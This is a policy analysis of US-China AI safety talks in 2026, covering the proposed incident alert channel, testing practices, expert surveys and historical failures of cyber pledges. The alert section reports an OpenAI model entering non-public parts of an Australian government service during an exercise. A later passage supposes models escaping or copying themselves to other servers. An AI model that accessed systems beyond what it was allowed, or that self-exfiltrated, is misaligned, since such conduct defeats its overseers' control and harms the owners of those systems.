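In 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed best practices, warnings about incidents and ways to test new models. These are much smaller steps than working on each other's servers. The items they announced did not include joint audits or hands-on hardening.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments had last held official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated those talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a way to manage risk. The Chinese agencies in supporting roles included the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which collects companies' reports of software flaws.

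According to Lawder, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced during the May 2026 Beijing summit that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. But Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides discussed the idea of a dialogue in May but did not formalise it.

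On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, without explaining how it would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the proposal did not include chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

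Trump's public comments that week were less encouraging. He posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department), Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

Both governments nevertheless announced an agreement on 26 September. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The two sides would hold an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The list does not mention the protocol that Bessent had announced in May. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes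 from escalating.

IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American version, which differs from the Chinese list only in calling the subject "super intelligence" instead of "AI". The Trump administration prefers that name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The difference could matter for the incident channel, because a criminal's misuse of an ordinary chatbot is plainly an AI incident but might not count as a "super intelligence" incident.

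In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination against the security risks of AI, according to the state news agency's account (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, ed. Xiong, 2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel, the testing practices or the May protocol. The leaders planned to meet again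 in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

| Item | Status after the Shenzhen meeting | Form of help |
|---|---|---|
| Best practices against misuse by non-state actors (May) | Bessent announced it; China's September list omits it | A published standard if the governments publish it, closer to training if experts exchange it privately |
| AI Dialogue (September) | Both governments agreed to it | None yet, though meetings could lead to any of the five |
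| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Both governments agreed to it, without public details | Warnings, which might include incident lessons |
| Best practices for testing models (November) | Bessent expected it | Mostly outside the five, since tests examine what a model does rather than who can steal it |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent announced it | None, since each side makes a promise about its own forces |

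The May protocol comes closest to security help, but "best practices" could mean several things. A terrorist group might steal a model's weights, pay for access under a false name or download a model that its developer gives away. Better security at the laboratory stops only the theft. Many leading Chinese models have public weights, so a protocol that covered only theft would not keep a terrorist group from using them.

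### What an incident alert would give away

A government can spend months removing sensitive details from the lessons of an incident before sharing them. But it has to send an alert while people are still working out what happened, so it has little time to decide what is safe to reveal.

A recent case suggests what such an alert might involve. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Washington would have wanted to assure Beijing quickly that American spies were not responsible. To be believed, Washington might have had to name the model and hand over logs of the model's actions, which could have revealed the abilities of a model that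 OpenAI had not released. The ministry's reply might have revealed whether its staff had noticed the intrusion.

Beijing would also have reason to doubt the explanation, because an intelligence service caught inside a foreign network could blame a runaway model. That excuse becomes more useful to spies each time governments accept it.

An alert about stolen weights carries a different risk. If a criminal gang copied an American model, Washington might warn Beijing so both could watch for attacks using it. But Chinese intelligence would also learn from the warning that a copy was held by people much easier to rob or bribe than an American laboratory. The sender could describe the expected attacks without saying where the model came from, though a capable intelligence service might guess.

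The governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what the recipient of a report should do. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel needs designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. He thinks the two sides can set these up without first trusting each other. A list of incident types would expose very little, since the governments could write it without describing any real incident.

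Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out to Lim and Kok that the plan leaves out private companies, which will usually learn of an incident first. If an American laboratory takes two days to tell its own government, a fast line to Beijing will not make up for the delay.

### American proposals

In her 2025 RAND commentary, Elmgren prefers nontechnical subjects, including risk management and incident reporting. One of her examples of the danger in technical work applies directly to Bessent's November plan. Someone who receives a test of a model's hacking ability could use it to train a model to hack better. Sharing general advice on testing, such as how long before release to begin, carries less of this risk than sharing the test questions.

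She also thinks the United States could learn from China. When she wrote, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing how such a system might work. China could advise Washington on which reports proved useful while revealing little about how any Chinese laboratory defends itself. An exchange is also easier to justify at home when both sides learn something.

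One objection to Elmgren's caution is that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. She partly agrees but replies that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up. Her reply is stronger for ways of improving models than for ordinary security, where a laboratory can find most of the basic advice in public documents.

Researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, have proposed shared guidelines and limited exchanges about misuse. Kyle Chan, a fellow there, suggests starting with technical information that reveals no sensitive details, but warns that distrust could hinder even this. Brookings has run an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University on AI in national security for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

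### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese officials have spoken in general terms in public. Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control and coordinating against its risks, and the commerce ministry promises close communication. These statements do not include an offer to share any particular standard, course or report.

Scholars have made more specific proposals. One at Tsinghua, whose views AI Safety in China summarises, calls a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow areas where both countries clearly face the same risk. She worries about attackers outside governments gaining cyber and biological capabilities. Her suggestions include exchanges on safety evaluation, agreed terms, communication about incidents, and scenario exercises that the two countries could run jointly or in parallel.

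She and Elmgren agree on incidents and general risk frameworks, but Elmgren would be cautious about work such as technical exchanges on evaluation. Parallel exercises are promising for security because each country could give its own staff the same invented break-in, without the other watching them respond, and the two could later compare only the general lessons.

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy also warns that small groups or individuals could obtain biological capabilities once limited to advanced state laboratories, and that governments could misread a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. These concerns are close to American ones, and the centre's scholars often meet Americans, so those scholars may favour cooperation more than the Chinese security services do.

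Chinese suspicion centres on American motives. In an article from East View Press, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai accuses American lobbying groups of running smear campaigns against China's AI industry to promote "decoupling", the separation of the two economies. Beijing has also objected to safety measures that might stop it from catching up. A Chinese official might therefore see a demanding security standard as a way to slow Chinese laboratories down, since the strictest protections slow research. To make the offer convincing, American laboratories would have to accept the same burden.

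### Kimmel's survey

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, ran the poll of twelve topics that ChinaTalk published in September. Seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks could make real progress despite the usual obstacles, and value meant the topic's importance in reducing serious risks.

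Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. The former officials rated only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair open-source software above 50% for feasibility. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were chemical, biological, nuclear and similar threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

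Bessent's May protocol therefore concerns a subject that scored well overall but that the former officials gave no better than even odds. They favoured repairing open-source software, which needs less agreement than most topics because each government can pay for repairs on its own. The close cooperation that Kimmel thinks this work would require is necessary only if the governments want to divide the work or share unfixed flaws directly.

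A sample this small can show very little. If one of the seven officials had answered 5 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by 0.43 points. If the seven were a random sample and their answers typically differed from the average by about one point, the margin of error would be about 0.9 points either way, so an average of 3.3 could reflect a true value from 2.4 to 4.2. The two groups' averages on a topic would have to differ by about 1.2 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

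They were not a random sample either, because Kimmel found the officials through his own professional connections and the other group through connections and referrals. People who know each other may share opinions and bad memories. All seven officials were American, so their answers cannot show what Beijing would find feasible. The survey is better read as thirteen informed opinions than as a measurement, but the officials' pessimism deserves some weight because they have seen such talks fail.

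### The sceptics' case

The best-known failure is a pledge made during Xi's state visit to Washington in 2015. Each government promised not to steal trade secrets online, or knowingly support such theft, to help its companies compete. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

China's 2015 pledge not to hack companies for commercial gain may have had some effect. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in 2014, before the pledge, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. A similar promise about AI would be even harder to apply, because the pledge did not cover spying for national security, and a stolen model could be as useful to an army as to a company.

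The 2015 pledge is a good reason to doubt any agreement to stop stealing model weights, but a weaker objection to security help, because a laboratory that follows a sound standard is better protected whether or not its rival keeps a promise.

Sceptics also point to unanswered calls. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called an accident. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese military did not accept a call from the American defence secretary. Both calls came just after the Americans had used force, when Chinese leaders had reasons not to appear willing to accept an explanation. A warning that a dangerous model had escaped would be more useful to its recipient than such an explanation, and the recipient could read it without agreeing to talk. But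 if the model had already damaged something in China, the politics could be much like those of 1999.

Talks can also end over unrelated disputes. China suspended several military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Placing the AI dialogue under the trade consultations also exposes it to disputes over tariffs and chips. It has survived some so far. The leaders still met in Shenzhen three days after the US Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions. A published standard is safer from such disputes because engineers can keep using it after talks end.

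The accusations of model copying are more recent. In a warning about distillation issued on 8 September, American agencies named six Chinese companies and said Beijing was probably aware of what they were doing. China called the accusation "groundless". Bessent proposed the notification system 12 days later, so the dispute did not prevent the talks. Advice on securing a model's weights does not make distillation easier, because distillation does not require the weights. But copiers could use advice on how a company spots customers who are copying its model to avoid detection.

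Some critics think China gains from long negotiations that change nothing. Kimmel accepts that both governments may want to talk without acting, either to look responsible or to delay binding rules. He recommends leaving export controls to economic talks and concentrating on risks that threaten both countries, beginning with exchanges of information that require little from either side. This approach addresses the fear of giving too much away, but not the complaint about delay. A deadline for publishing a first list of incident types would give outsiders a simple way to tell whether the talks were making progress.

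### What the talks themselves reveal

Former American officials see a benefit even in talks that produce no agreement, because Washington learns from them how far China has progressed and where it is weak. Elmgren also gives better knowledge of Chinese counterparts as a reason to engage. The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s support this view, since American scientists learned about weaknesses in Chinese warheads partly from what their hosts asked for.

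AI talks could be revealing in the same way. If Chinese officials repeatedly asked how to stop a model from copying itself to another server, the Americans might suspect that a Chinese laboratory had seen this happen. If the officials asked nothing about securing model weights, they might be confident in their defences or might not have thought much about the problem, and an intelligence service would need other evidence to tell which.

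China can also learn from American questions. It may have less to gain, because American companies already publish much about their models' failures, but an American delegation's questions could still reveal which failures worry its government most. Each side can limit such leaks by sending diplomats who know little about the laboratories. Kimmel wants governments to draw on company and academic experts because much of the relevant knowledge lies outside government. Those experts would understand more of what the other side said, but they could also reveal more.
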